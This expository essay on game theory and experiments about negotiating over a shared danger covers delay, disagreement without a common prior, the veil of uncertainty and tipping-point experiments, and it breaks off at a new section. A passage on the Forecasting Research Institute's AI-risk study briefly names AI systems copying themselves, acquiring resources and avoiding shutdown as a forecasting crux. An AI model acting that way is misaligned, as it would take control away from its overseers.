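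A threatened suspension works better, because it harms the parties only if they fail to agree. A growing danger makes the threat more frightening, so a shorter suspension would be enough. But the danger also gives both sides a stronger reason to end the suspension early and resume talks, and if they expect to do that, the threat no longer works.

Delay is therefore useful only if the parties learn something from it. Two governments that each suspect the other may have the better plan could benefit from a few rounds of delay, despite the harm it does. If they already know that their interests conflict, they have nothing to learn by waiting, and a coin toss or a compromise would spare them that harm.

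### Waiting to see what others do

Even without negotiating, parties may delay to learn from each other. Suppose many states are each considering a precaution that costs 55 and protects only the state that takes it, so none can free ride. An alarmed state expects the protection to be worth 75, so acting now would gain it 20. But if it waits briefly, it can see how many others act and avoid spending 55 if the danger turns out to be Low.

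If all the alarmed states acted at once, each would rather wait and watch the others. If none acted, nobody would learn anything by waiting. In equilibrium, just enough of them act that seeing nobody act would lower an alarmed state's estimate from 0.75 to about 0.55, where the precaution is no longer worth taking.

Three times as many states receive alarming evidence when the danger is High as when it is Low, so if the chance that nobody acts is p when the danger is Low, it is about p³ when the danger is High. For inaction to lower the estimate from 0.75 to 0.55, the ratio p³/p must be about 0.41, which makes p about 0.64 and p³ about 0.26. So when the danger is High, and three-quarters of the states have alarming evidence, the chance that nobody acts is still 26%. In that case, each state takes the others' inaction as reassurance, and they all give up the precaution.

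This example follows the logic of a 1994 model by Chamley and Gale, described in *Who goes first* (Wagner 2018). In that model, people choose when to make a yes-or-no decision and learn only from what others do. When they can respond quickly, waiting ends almost at once, but they may all ignore their own evidence and follow the others, which economists call an informational cascade. A short wait reveals too little to change anyone's decision.

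Wagner contrasts this with Murto and Välimäki (2014), *Delay and information aggregation in stopping games with private information*, and with earlier work by Gul and Lundholm, where people choose from a continuous range of actions. These models produce delay but not cascades. A state that can take precautions of different sizes may likewise reveal more about its evidence than one that can only accept or reject a complete ban.

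In Wagner's own model, people also learn from what happens to whoever moves first. His example is Werner Forssmann, a young German doctor who in 1929 pushed a tube along a vein into his own heart. Others had tested the procedure on animals decades earlier, but most people believed it would kill a human. Once Forssmann survived, other doctors could benefit from his discovery without taking the same risk.

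In this model, when information is fairly evenly distributed, too few people go first because each hopes someone else will. When it is more unequal, a poorly informed person may eventually act regardless of the true state, while better-informed people become less and less likely to act. In a group of laboratories, the one with the weakest evidence could therefore run the experiment that all the others learn from.

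Unlike Forssmann's experiment, a dangerous experiment could harm everyone waiting for the result if it failed. Others can learn more safely from a laboratory that chooses restraint, but they mainly learn how much it gives up by doing so. They may never find out whether the accident it was trying to prevent would have happened.

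## What if the parties share their evidence and still disagree?

In almost every example so far, the leader and the laggard start from a common prior, so they would reach the same estimate of the danger if they pooled their evidence. Real governments can read the same scientific report and still disagree. Private information cannot explain that disagreement, and more disclosure may not resolve it.

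### Why honest estimates should converge

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people must hold the same estimate of a danger if they start from a common prior, each applies Bayes' rule correctly to their own evidence, and their estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Neither has to know the other's evidence.

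To see why, suppose it were common knowledge that the leader puts the probability of danger at 0.7 and the laggard puts it at 0.4. In every situation consistent with their common knowledge, the leader's evidence leads it to 0.7, so the overall probability of danger across those situations must be 0.7. By the same reasoning, the laggard's estimates imply that this probability is 0.4. But a common prior gives only one probability of danger across the same situations, so the two estimates cannot differ.

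Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* how parties can reach this point. If each party can distinguish only finitely many situations, they need only keep telling each other their estimates and revising them. In the running example, one exchange is enough because only an alarming signal can produce an estimate of 0.75.

Agreement can take several exchanges of estimates. Suppose there are nine equally likely scenarios, and the danger is real only in the third and fourth. From its tests, the leader can tell only whether the truth lies in scenarios 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, while the laggard can tell only whether it lies in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. If the truth is scenario 1, the leader announces a probability of 1/3 and the laggard announces 1/2. The leader repeats 1/3. The laggard now rules out scenario 4, because the leader would have become certain of the danger after hearing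 1/2, and lowers its own estimate to 1/3. Parties can therefore repeat conflicting estimates many times and then suddenly agree.

The parties may agree on an estimate that sharing their evidence would show to be wrong. Suppose each party runs one test with an even chance of a positive result, and a system is dangerous if the two results match and safe if they differ. Each party estimates the probability of danger at 0.5 and learns nothing from hearing the other's identical estimate, but if they shared their results, they would know whether the system was dangerous. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare, but these cases are still a reason to exchange data as well as conclusions.

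### Which condition fails between governments?

A party with a reason to slant its reports does not announce its real estimate, so the estimates never become common knowledge. Secrecy has the same effect. Leaders may also handle evidence badly, for example by ignoring bad news. Each of these problems can leave honest scientists on two sides in disagreement, even if they would agree if they met in person.

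The common prior is the hardest condition to defend. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) notes that Aumann recognised his theorem could count as evidence against it, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree about probabilities.

Parties may also disagree about how reliable the evidence is. Suppose the leader and the laggard both start at even odds that the technology is dangerous, and both see the same alarming test result. The laggard thinks such tests are right 75% of the time, and the leader thinks 55%. The laggard now puts the probability of danger at 0.75, and the leader puts it at 0.55. A second alarming result raises these to 0.9 and about 0.6, so the shared evidence has widened the gap.

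The parties may still be able to make a deal. If restraint costs the leader 80 and the laggard 30, as before, the leader now expects to lose 20 by signing and the laggard expects to gain 60. A payment of between 20 and 60 from the laggard to the leader would therefore satisfy both, though the disagreement has raised the minimum the leader will accept. No deal would be possible if the leader's initial estimate had been 5% instead of 50%. The two results would then have raised that estimate only to about 7%, and the leader would want at least 73 to sign, which is more than the laggard would pay.

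### Why lasting disagreement need not cause delay

Parties can also disagree about who will have more bargaining power later in the talks. Each may expect allies, a mediator or future evidence to favour its side. Many writers have blamed delay on this optimism, because no immediate settlement can satisfy both parties if each expects to get better terms by waiting.

Yildiz (2003), in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, found that this argument depends on how soon the talks end. In his model, bargaining power comes from the chance to make an offer, and both parties can be too confident that they will get that chance.

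Suppose an agreement is worth 100 today, 60 in the next round and nothing after that. Suppose also that each party is certain it will make the final offer, which the other will have to accept. Each then expects to get 60 by waiting and won't accept less today. An agreement worth 100 can't give both parties 60, so they wait.

With two more rounds, the agreement is worth 100 in the first round, then 60, 36 and 21.6. Each party is still certain that it will make every remaining offer. If they reach the third round, they will wait for the fourth, as before. A party that refuses an offer in the second round therefore expects to get all 21.6 in the fourth. Whoever makes the second-round offer must concede that 21.6 out of 60 and keeps 38.4. So each party expects at most 38.4 from waiting. The 100 available in the first round is enough to give both parties that much, so they agree immediately.

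Yildiz proves that if both parties know they will remain optimistic enough for long enough about their shares of a future deal, they settle at once. Each expects the other to stay stubborn, so neither has much to gain by waiting. The result doesn't cover a laboratory that expects to win the race outright without a deal, which may refuse to negotiate however stubborn its rival is.

A deadline brings back the delay, because bargaining power matters most when there will be no further offers. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) shows that optimistic parties tend to settle at the last minute, and that optimism about a coming election similarly delays agreement.

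### Waiting for the evidence to convert the other side

Optimism also causes delay when the parties expect to learn. A party that believes it is right also believes that future evidence will probably show this. Yildiz (2004) argues in *Waiting to Persuade* that each side may therefore delay agreement until the other has seen that evidence.

A case with two periods shows the effect. The leader and the laggard can divide a gain of 100 now or 90 in a year, after a public test of the technology. If the test supports one party's view of the danger, the other will give way and accept 20% of the gain. Each party thinks it 80% likely that the test will support its own view. Each therefore expects a share of

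0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

which is 61.2 out of next year's 90. Together they want 122.4 today, so they wait for the test and lose 10.

Suppose both sides hold their views so firmly that the test would move the split only to 52–48. Each is as confident as before that the test will support its view, but expects only 51.2% of 90, or about 46, from waiting, so they can sign today. Optimism caused delay in the first case only because each side expected the test to change the other's mind.

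The wait is wasteful whichever way the test turns out. If the leader will get 80% of 90 after the test, both parties would do better by splitting 100 the same way now. But they disagree about who will get the 80%, so neither will offer it to the other.

In Yildiz's full model, the parties learn a little each round from who gets to make the offer. Suppose each party gives itself a 75% chance of making any given offer, holds this belief about as firmly as if it rested on eight earlier rounds, and loses 1% of the deal's value per round. His equations then imply that the parties let nine rounds pass before settling, losing almost 9% of the gain. The chances they give themselves, which added up to 150% at the start, still add up to about 124% when they settle. The disagreement would take 388 rounds to shrink to a level that could never cause delay. If their beliefs were ten times as firm, they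 would settle immediately.

The parties stop waiting when the evidence no longer changes minds quickly enough to justify the delay. In his 2010 review, which also corrects an error in the earlier proof, Yildiz calculates that this kind of waiting can use up about 17% of the gain.

The best evidence he cites comes from courts. Watanabe (2006) fitted a similar model to Florida malpractice claims from 1985 to 1999, which took 1.7 years on average to settle. Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 96%, while defendants put it at 30%. Plaintiffs actually won about half the time. The model reproduces the pattern of delays fairly well, but Watanabe inferred the beliefs from behaviour, so the estimates are only as reliable as the model. A lawsuit also has a judge who will eventually impose a result, while negotiations between states usually have no equivalent.

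### Can optimism on both sides cause a war?

Political scientists have argued over a closely related question, whether two rational states can go to war because each privately expects to do well. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made this explanation for war famous, but Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, claim that it is incoherent.

In a simple dice game, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. A naive player would accept with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with those numbers, a 4 can at best tie, so Alice should decline with a 4, and by the same reasoning so should Bob. A 5 can then at best tie, so both should decline with a 5 too. That leaves only sixes, which always tie and cost the fee, so nobody ever plays.

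A state that sees its opponent willing to fight should infer that the opponent has good reason to fight. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause a war if the states have a common prior, war is publicly known when it occurs, and either side can choose to settle instead. The result holds even if leaders ignore bad news, and in some cases without a common prior.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, dispute the last condition. In the usual model, one state makes a final offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the second state has a 75% chance of winning if it is strong and a 25% chance if it is weak. A strong state then needs at least 65 to stay at peace, and a weak one needs at least 15. Offering 65 guarantees peace, but the first state expects to do better by offering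 15 if it thinks the chance that the second is strong is below about 71%. War happens exactly when the first state is optimistic enough to offer 15 and the second is strong.

Fey and Ramsay object that the first state learns from the refusal that its opponent is strong, and would now make a better offer if the rules of the game allowed it. Slantchev and Tarar answer that, when the opponent could have any of three or more levels of strength, a refusal can leave the first state optimistic enough to make another offer that is too low. They also find that if the first state could always prolong the talks, it would never concede anything, because its opponent could not fight without its consent. They consider this absurd, since a dissatisfied state can attack.

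In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay consider models in which either side can start a war. They find that war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. So the two pairs of researchers disagree partly about the facts of crises and partly about what should count as an explanation. Neither pair disputes that private information can lead to war when one side can act alone.

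Talks over a shared danger resemble Slantchev and Tarar's model more than the dice game, because any party can block a treaty and carry on alone. Fey and Ramsay's theorem therefore does not guarantee that rational parties will reason their way to an agreement.

### An attempt to narrow estimates of AI risk

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, spent about eight weeks testing whether argument could bring people's estimates of AI risk closer together. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 22 participants formed a concerned group of specialists and a sceptical group made up mostly of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

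Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The groups then looked for cruxes, the questions answerable by 2030 that would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

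The participants knew each other's estimates and had weeks to explain them, so with a common prior their estimates should have moved much closer together. The researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other, and thought the disagreement came more from different expectations about the more distant future than from different forecasts up to 2030. But the sample was small, and the participants weren't negotiating. The estimates also predate several years of rapid progress in AI.

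Later evidence has not settled the argument. In 2025 the institute scored short-term forecasts that experts and superforecasters had made in a separate 2022 tournament. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, but forecasters' accuracy was not clearly related to how much they worried about extinction.

If the expected crux is typical, Yildiz's argument implies that parties who disagree this deeply would gain little by waiting for evidence to change each other's minds, so their disagreement alone is not a good reason to postpone a deal. They would still have to find terms acceptable to a party that thinks the danger is close to zero.

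### How an observer could tell the difference

The most direct way to test whether private information explains a gap in the parties' estimates is to have them exchange evidence that they can check. If it does, the gap should close. If the gap stays open, the parties probably started from different priors or disagree about how to read the evidence. The test fails if either side has held something back, and an outsider may be unable to rule that out.

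The timing of agreement offers another clue to the cause of delay. When the cause is private information, delay is possible but not certain. A party with a lot to gain from a deal often signs early, so similar negotiations should end at very different times. In Yildiz's model of persuasion, both sides know from the start that they will wait and until when. This contrast is sharpest when both sides hold their beliefs equally firmly. Otherwise, the settlement date may depend on what they learn.

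An observer can also look at what makes the parties change their positions. If a refusal reflects private information, the other side can learn from it, so positions should shift as the silence continues. If the disagreement comes from known differences in priors, the other side learns nothing new from a refusal. The parties should then change their positions after outside events, such as a published test or an accident, even if nobody has said anything in the negotiations.

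Willingness to bet may be the best sign of whether the parties have different priors or private information. With a common prior, a party offered a bet on the next test should wonder what the other side knows, and rational parties would refuse to bet. Parties with different priors may accept because each can expect to win. Yildiz describes lawsuits in which both sides agree on a high payment if the defendant loses and a low one if the defendant wins, and then go to trial anyway. An equivalent for a shared danger would be a treaty in which restraint begins only if a named test gives an alarming result. A leader that considers such a result unlikely should expect to lose little by signing. If it claims to see little danger but refuses, it may have private evidence that the test will go badly, or it may distrust whoever runs the test.

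These signs are harder to read when the parties do not know each other's priors. A party's confidence is then also private information, and Yildiz expects each side to try to look more optimistic and more stubborn than it is. A government that insists no evidence could change its mind may believe this, or it may be trying to discourage others from persuading it.

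## Does a shared risk assessment make agreement more likely?

Governments that interpret evidence differently may still agree to work from one estimate. A shared risk assessment is a risk estimate that all parties have seen, know the others have seen, and accept as a basis for talks. In climate negotiations, the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews published research, come closest to this.

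An assessment can answer up to four questions: whether the danger is real, how large it is, where the threshold for catastrophe lies, and who will suffer. One answer may make agreement easier while another makes it harder.

### Is the danger real, and how large is it?

In the running example, an assessment that pooled both parties' signals would let them reach the agreement they otherwise miss.

However, a vague assessment can do harm. Suppose the leader would lose 45 by restraining itself and the laggard 30, and each would lose 100 if the danger were High. At even odds of High danger, both parties sign, and the leader gains 5 on average and the laggard 20. Both would do better with a study that established whether the danger was High, because they would then restrain themselves only when it was, and their average gains would rise to 27.5 and 35.

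Now suppose the study only moves the probability to 60% or 40%, with each equally likely. At 60%, both parties still sign. At 40%, the agreement is worth 40 to each party, so the laggard still wants it but the leader refuses. The average joint gain falls from 25 to 22.5. A payment between 5 and 10 from the laggard would persuade the leader to sign, so the study does harm only if the parties cannot pay each other.

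A more exact estimate of the damage may make no difference. Vosooghi and Caparrós (2022), in *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements*, cite a survey in which estimates of the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide range from about $13 to about $2,387. All of these estimates would justify a measure costing $10 a ton, but the parties would need to know more to decide whether one costing $50 was justified.

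### The veil of uncertainty

Learning who will suffer can prevent an agreement. Suppose that one of two parties will lose 100, and that each is equally likely to be the victim as far as anyone knows. An agreement would avert the loss and cost each party 40. Each expects to lose 50 without it, so both sign and gain 10 on average. If they learn who the victim is before signing, the other party would lose 40 by signing and has no reason to agree on these terms.

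If an assessment identifies the exposed party before the two parties sign, that party would gain 60 from an agreement, but the other would lose 40 and refuse. The agreement would still prevent a loss of 100 at a total cost of 80, and the other party would sign if the exposed party paid it between 40 and 60. If no payment is possible, both parties would have done better to agree beforehand not to commission the assessment.

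Economists call this helpful ignorance the veil of uncertainty. Partial ignorance can be enough for agreement. If the assessment shows only that one party is 60% likely to be the victim, the other still faces an expected loss of 40, which is just enough to make it sign.

Secret research by one party can prevent an agreement just as a public assessment can. Suppose the leader may have privately learned who the victim is. A leader that knows it is safe will not sign, so the laggard's signature matters only if the leader knows it is the victim or doesn't know who is. If the laggard thinks there is an even chance that the leader knows, it should put its own chance of being the victim at one in three whenever the leader is willing to sign. Protection is then worth only 33 to the laggard, so it refuses. Agreement remains possible only if the laggard puts the chance that the leader knows at one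 in three or less.

### When does learning hurt?

Na and Shin (1998) applied this idea to environmental treaties. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) reports that Na and Shin showed the veil of uncertainty can help such treaties succeed, and that later papers confirmed that learning can do harm. Vosooghi and Caparrós describe Na and Shin's model as one in which three countries negotiate once. In models of this kind, a country that stays out expects the others to keep cooperating without it, much as the Kyoto Protocol survived when Canada left.

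To see how the harm arises, suppose that three countries each gain 1 on average from every unit of emissions cut anywhere, and that cutting q units costs a country q²/2, the formula Na and Shin used. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because a second would cost it more than it gained. If the countries count the benefits to all three, each cuts 3 units and gains 9 − 4.5 = 4.5.

If one country leaves, the other two cut 2 units each and the leaver cuts 1. The leaver gains 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, exactly what it would get by staying. Economists usually assume that an indifferent country stays, so all three sign.

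Now suppose the countries learn before signing that a unit is worth 0.5 to one, 1 to another and 1.5 to the third. The country with the least to gain gets nothing from the full agreement and 2.6 by leaving, so it leaves. No agreement between two countries is stable either, since one of the two always does better alone.

Payments between countries can reverse this result. The three countries need 2.625, 4.5 and 5.625 to stay in the agreement, a total of 12.75, and the full agreement produces 13.5. So the country with the most to gain can pay the one with the least about 3, and all three sign. This leaves a surplus of 0.75, whereas identical countries had none. Differences between countries can therefore make an agreement more stable if payments are possible.

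Learning also helps when the uncertain fact is the same for everyone. Suppose a unit is worth either 0.5 or 1.5 to every country, with equal chance. The countries sign in either case, but if they know the value, they can match their cuts to it.

| What the countries learn before they sign | Who signs | Total cuts | Joint gain compared with no cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | 9 | 13.5 |
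| Who benefits most, without payments | Nobody | 3 | 7.25 |
| Who benefits most, with payments | All three | 9 | 13.5 |
| How large the common benefit is | All three | 4.5 or 13.5 | 16.9 on average |

Later research supports the example. Vosooghi and Caparrós report that Kolstad (2007) and Finus and Pintassilgo used more general models and found that learning does not always do harm. In *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) call the idea that ignorance helps a paradox, since governments often use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. In a 2009 version of the paper, they argue that learning hurts only in exceptional conditions, and they propose a mechanism that can make it beneficial in those conditions.

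Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, studied a climate model in which world regions differ widely and both the costs and benefits of cutting emissions are uncertain. When they allowed payments between regions to discourage free riding, their conclusions about learning were much more positive than those drawn from simpler models.

When countries learn the facts also matters. Kolstad and Ulph (2008) distinguished full learning, where countries know the facts before they decide whether to join, from partial learning, where they join first and learn the facts before they set their cuts. In the three-country example, a country that must decide before it knows its own benefit expects 4.5 from joining and only 4.25 from staying out, so all three join without any payments. But once the benefits are known, the country that benefits least would want to leave, so the agreement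 lasts only if something keeps that country in.

These results come from models that assume the facts arrive from outside. In Vosooghi and Caparrós's own model, a body like the IPCC wants the best outcome for the world and can withhold findings but not invent them. If it is imperfectly informed, it sometimes stays silent when a finding would move countries away from that outcome. A government could therefore have reason to wonder why even a well-meaning assessor is silent.

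### How a known threshold changes the incentives

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, showed in theory that fear of crossing a known threshold can remove the temptation to free ride, because if every other party does exactly its share, the remaining party's contribution decides whether there is a catastrophe.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, turned the model into an experiment. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten and gave each student €31, of which €11 was for buying poker chips for the group. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to every player in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15.

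A fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. A player's earnings depend on what the other nine do:

| What the other nine do | Player buys 15 chips | Player buys none |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 15 each | €32.50 | €22.75 |
| Buy none | €10.75 | €16.00 |

No player gains by cheating when it expects the others to do their share, or by contributing alone. This is a coordination problem, so the players need only assure each other that they will all contribute.

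Now suppose the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, with equal chance. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, which would leave each player with €30. But a player who didn't buy the ten expensive chips would save €10. That player would lose €0.50 in payments from the chips and raise the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, for a net gain of €8. Every player has the same incentive, and if none of them buys the expensive chips, catastrophe is certain.

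The width of the range determines which situation the players are in. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/R. An expensive chip is worth its price to the player who buys it only if

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that R can be at most 15.8. With a narrower range, everyone's contributing is an equilibrium. With a wider one, the incentive to free ride returns.

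Uncertainty about the damage should matter much less. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, its average is still €15, and even the smallest loss would exceed what a player saves by cheating.

### What the groups did

Before buying chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. When the threshold and the damage were both known, eight of ten groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the two that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When only the damage was uncertain, all ten groups avoided catastrophe. When the threshold was uncertain, no group did enough to be safe, and 16 of 20 groups did not reduce the chance of catastrophe at all.

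In a second paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the predicted dividing line of 15.8 chips with narrower ranges. The table combines the two papers:

| Threshold | Loss | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
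| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

In the 145 to 155 range, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The difference between this range and a known threshold was not statistically significant, but both differed significantly from the wider ranges. For the known threshold and the widest range, the second paper reports the same success rates and shares of kept pledges as the first, so these are probably the same groups, not a replication.

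The pledges were cheap talk, and they worked as theory would suggest. When the threshold was known, each player wanted to keep their pledge if the others kept theirs, but when it was uncertain, players used proposals and pledges to get others to contribute. They proposed higher targets than players who knew the threshold, about 166 chips on average compared with 152, but bought about half as many.

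Even the groups that failed bought some chips, whereas the theory predicts that purely selfish players would buy none. With the threshold between 100 and 200, groups bought an average of 77 chips, because many players bought the ten cheap ones.

No player in these experiments had private information, and the threshold was equally unknown to everyone. The failures show the effect of shared ignorance, but they can't be used to estimate how often secrecy about a threshold causes negotiations to fail. The players also had identical costs and potential losses, unlike the leader and the laggard.

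### Do the results hold up?

Other researchers have found the same effect in longer games. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) reports that groups always reached a known threshold but were generally less successful when the threshold was uncertain, including when the players did not know the probabilities. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated two parts of that experiment in Australia and added a warning halfway through.

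Their groups each had six players, who started with $40 apiece and contributed over ten rounds. If a group's contributions totaled less than the threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew at first only that it was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of them unexpectedly learned a narrower range.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Average contribution | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
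|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to between $84 and $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to between $108 and $132 | $124 | 70% |

The original experiment produced almost the same averages, at €121 for a known threshold and €101 for an uncertain one. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the later rounds. But with ten groups of each kind, the difference between success rates of 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Only 20% of the groups that received the narrow warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, although this would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120.

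Groups are less likely to reach a known threshold when it requires larger contributions. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a later manuscript by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports on 750 people who played a similar game online in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens. Every group reached the threshold when it was known to be 100 tokens, half of the group's total, but only 64% did when it was known to be 150, three-quarters of the total.

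A simplified version with a single round suggests why. A player who contributes 20 tokens keeps 20 if the group succeeds and 2 if it fails. A player who contributes nothing, and so causes the group to fail, keeps 4. Contributing is worthwhile if the player thinks it at least 11% likely that the others will do their share. When the share rises to 30 tokens, the player keeps 10 after a success and 1 after a failure, so the required likelihood rises to 33%.

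The same experiment tested the effect of bad news. Some groups first heard that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 145 and 155. They contributed much more afterwards, but only 36% reached 150, compared with 28% of the groups that had known from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200. The difference was not significant.

The effect of an uncertain threshold may depend on how contributions are combined. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* compares groups whose contributions add up with groups whose success depends on the smallest contribution. Uncertainty about the threshold did not affect contributions in the first kind of group, but it was particularly damaging in the second, where nobody could make up for a player who gave too little. Non-binding pledges helped both kinds of group.

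An uncertain threshold may also be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. They also describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues with a known threshold and unequal players. In each group of six, three players had to contribute the maximum in the first three rounds, while the other three had to contribute nothing, which left them richer. Without pledges, the richer players went on giving much less. When everyone could make pledges, groups succeeded far more often, because the rich could promise to make up the difference and the poor were willing to trust them.

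### When players have separate information

Two other experiments come closer to the problem of private estimates. In *Crossing the Point of No Return*, Fischbacher, Güth and Levati (2011) put 384 students in groups of four and gave each student a number from 3 to 8. The sum of a group's four numbers was the threshold its contributions had to reach. In some groups, all four players had the same number and knew this, so they knew the threshold. In others, the numbers were drawn separately and each player saw only their own.

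In principle, having a common number should not have mattered, since any group could reach the threshold if each player contributed their own number. But when failure cost the players half their earnings, groups with a common number succeeded more often. Players with private numbers tended to contribute more than their number when it was low and less when it was high, perhaps because those with high numbers guessed that others needed to give less and thought it unfair to give more. When failure cost only 9% of earnings, a common number made no difference, and by the end almost every group failed.

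A common number helped mainly when it was low. When it was high, everyone had to contribute a lot, whereas a player with a high private number might have partners with low ones. A common number also gave everyone an equal share, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of shared information from the effect of equal shares.

In Stangenberg and Xu's *You Know, So I Know!* (2025), two players each had 10 units and could contribute 0, 5 or 10. The threshold was equally likely to be 10 or 20, and reaching it earned each player 15. For a small fee, a player could buy a private signal about the threshold that was right 90% of the time.

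Without signals, 27% of pairs reached the threshold. When players could buy signals secretly, 39% did. When each player could also see whether the other had bought a signal, but not what it said, 50% did. Among pairs in which both players bought signals, 69% reached the threshold when they could see each other's purchases and 54% when they could not.

Two signals bought by different players agree 82% of the time. A player who sees a warning of a high threshold, and knows that the other player also bought a signal, can therefore expect the other to have seen the same warning and to contribute in full. The study is a working paper. A programming error affected about 6% of the observations in some sessions, but the researchers corrected the payoffs and found no sign that the error had changed behaviour.

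Information can also reduce protection. Stangenberg and Xu describe a 2024 study by Deb and colleagues in which players with unequal risks could seek information about an uncertain threshold. Groups provided less protection as a result, partly because players did not adjust their beliefs enough and partly because of the unequal risks.

### Conditions under which an assessment helps

The theory and experiments suggest that an assessment is more likely to bring agreement under these conditions:

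- The new information concerns a danger the parties have in common. In the three-country example, learning the size of a common benefit raises the joint gain by a quarter, while learning who benefits most ends the agreement. The evidence for this condition comes from models.
- If the assessment reveals who will suffer, the parties can pay each other or have already bound themselves. Dellink and Finus's climate model supports payments. The case for signing first rests on theory, and on the assumption that nobody can leave afterwards.
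- The estimate of the threshold is precise enough that each party's own contribution matters. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, four of ten groups made themselves safe when the range was 10 chips wide, and none did when it was 20.
- Reaching the threshold leaves each party with enough to protect. Success at a known threshold fell from 100% to 64% when the required contribution rose from half of the players' tokens to three-quarters.
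- The parties stand to lose a lot if they fail. In Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment, common information improved the results when failure cost half of earnings and had no effect when it cost 9%.
- Each party knows that the others have looked at the evidence too. Stangenberg and Xu found that this raised success by 11 percentage points, in pairs of players with equal stakes.

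## How can a warning be made believable to a rival?

A shared assessment is only as reliable as its evidence, much of which may belong to parties with a stake in the result. In the running example, the laggard could give the leader the same warning whether or not its tests were alarming. To make the warning believable, the laggard can either do something it would not do unless it were alarmed or show evidence that the leader can check.

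### Giving something up before the talks

A costly signal is an action that reveals what a party knows because the sacrifice would not be worthwhile to a party that knew otherwise. Suppose the laggard can publicly give up something of value before the talks, such as a profitable contract or several weeks of work. The leader infers that the laggard is alarmed if it does this and reassured if it doesn't. Restraint again means a loss of 80 for the leader and 30 for the laggard.

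A reassured laggard might make the sacrifice to fool the leader, but it gains less from being believed than an alarmed laggard does. As calculated earlier, it gains 20 if the leader is alarmed, and it puts the probability of that at 0.375, so its average gain is 0.375 × 20 = 7.5. An alarmed laggard gains 60 if the leader is alarmed and thinks this more likely, so its average gain is 0.625 × 60 = 37.5.

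A sacrifice between 7.5 and 37.5 is worthwhile for an alarmed laggard but not for a reassured one. An alarmed leader that sees the laggard make such a sacrifice estimates the danger at 0.9 and signs the agreement.

The laggard makes the sacrifice whenever it is alarmed, which is half the time, so it loses 3.75 on average if it makes the smallest sacrifice that works. The parties then keep about 18.1 of the 21.9 they would gain on average if they could see each other's evidence. However, the leader may insist on stronger proof than it needs. If it expects a sacrifice of 37.5, the parties keep only 3.1, all of which goes to the leader. The payment of 25 described earlier wastes nothing, but the leader must agree to it first, whereas the laggard can make a sacrifice without anyone's consent.

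The leader also needs to know roughly what the laggard has given up. A laboratory may pause a project that it was about to cancel anyway. If the laggard appears to lose 10 from a pause but really loses 5, a reassured laggard gains 2.5 on average by pausing, so the leader can't treat the pause as proof.

Even a convincing sacrifice shows only what the laggard believes. Suppose the laggard thinks its tests are right 75% of the time, but the leader thinks they are right 55% of the time. An alarmed leader that is sure the laggard is sincere then raises its estimate from 0.75 to about 0.79, which is still too low for it to sign. To raise the estimate further, the laggard would have to let the leader's own scientists judge the tests.

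### Leading by example

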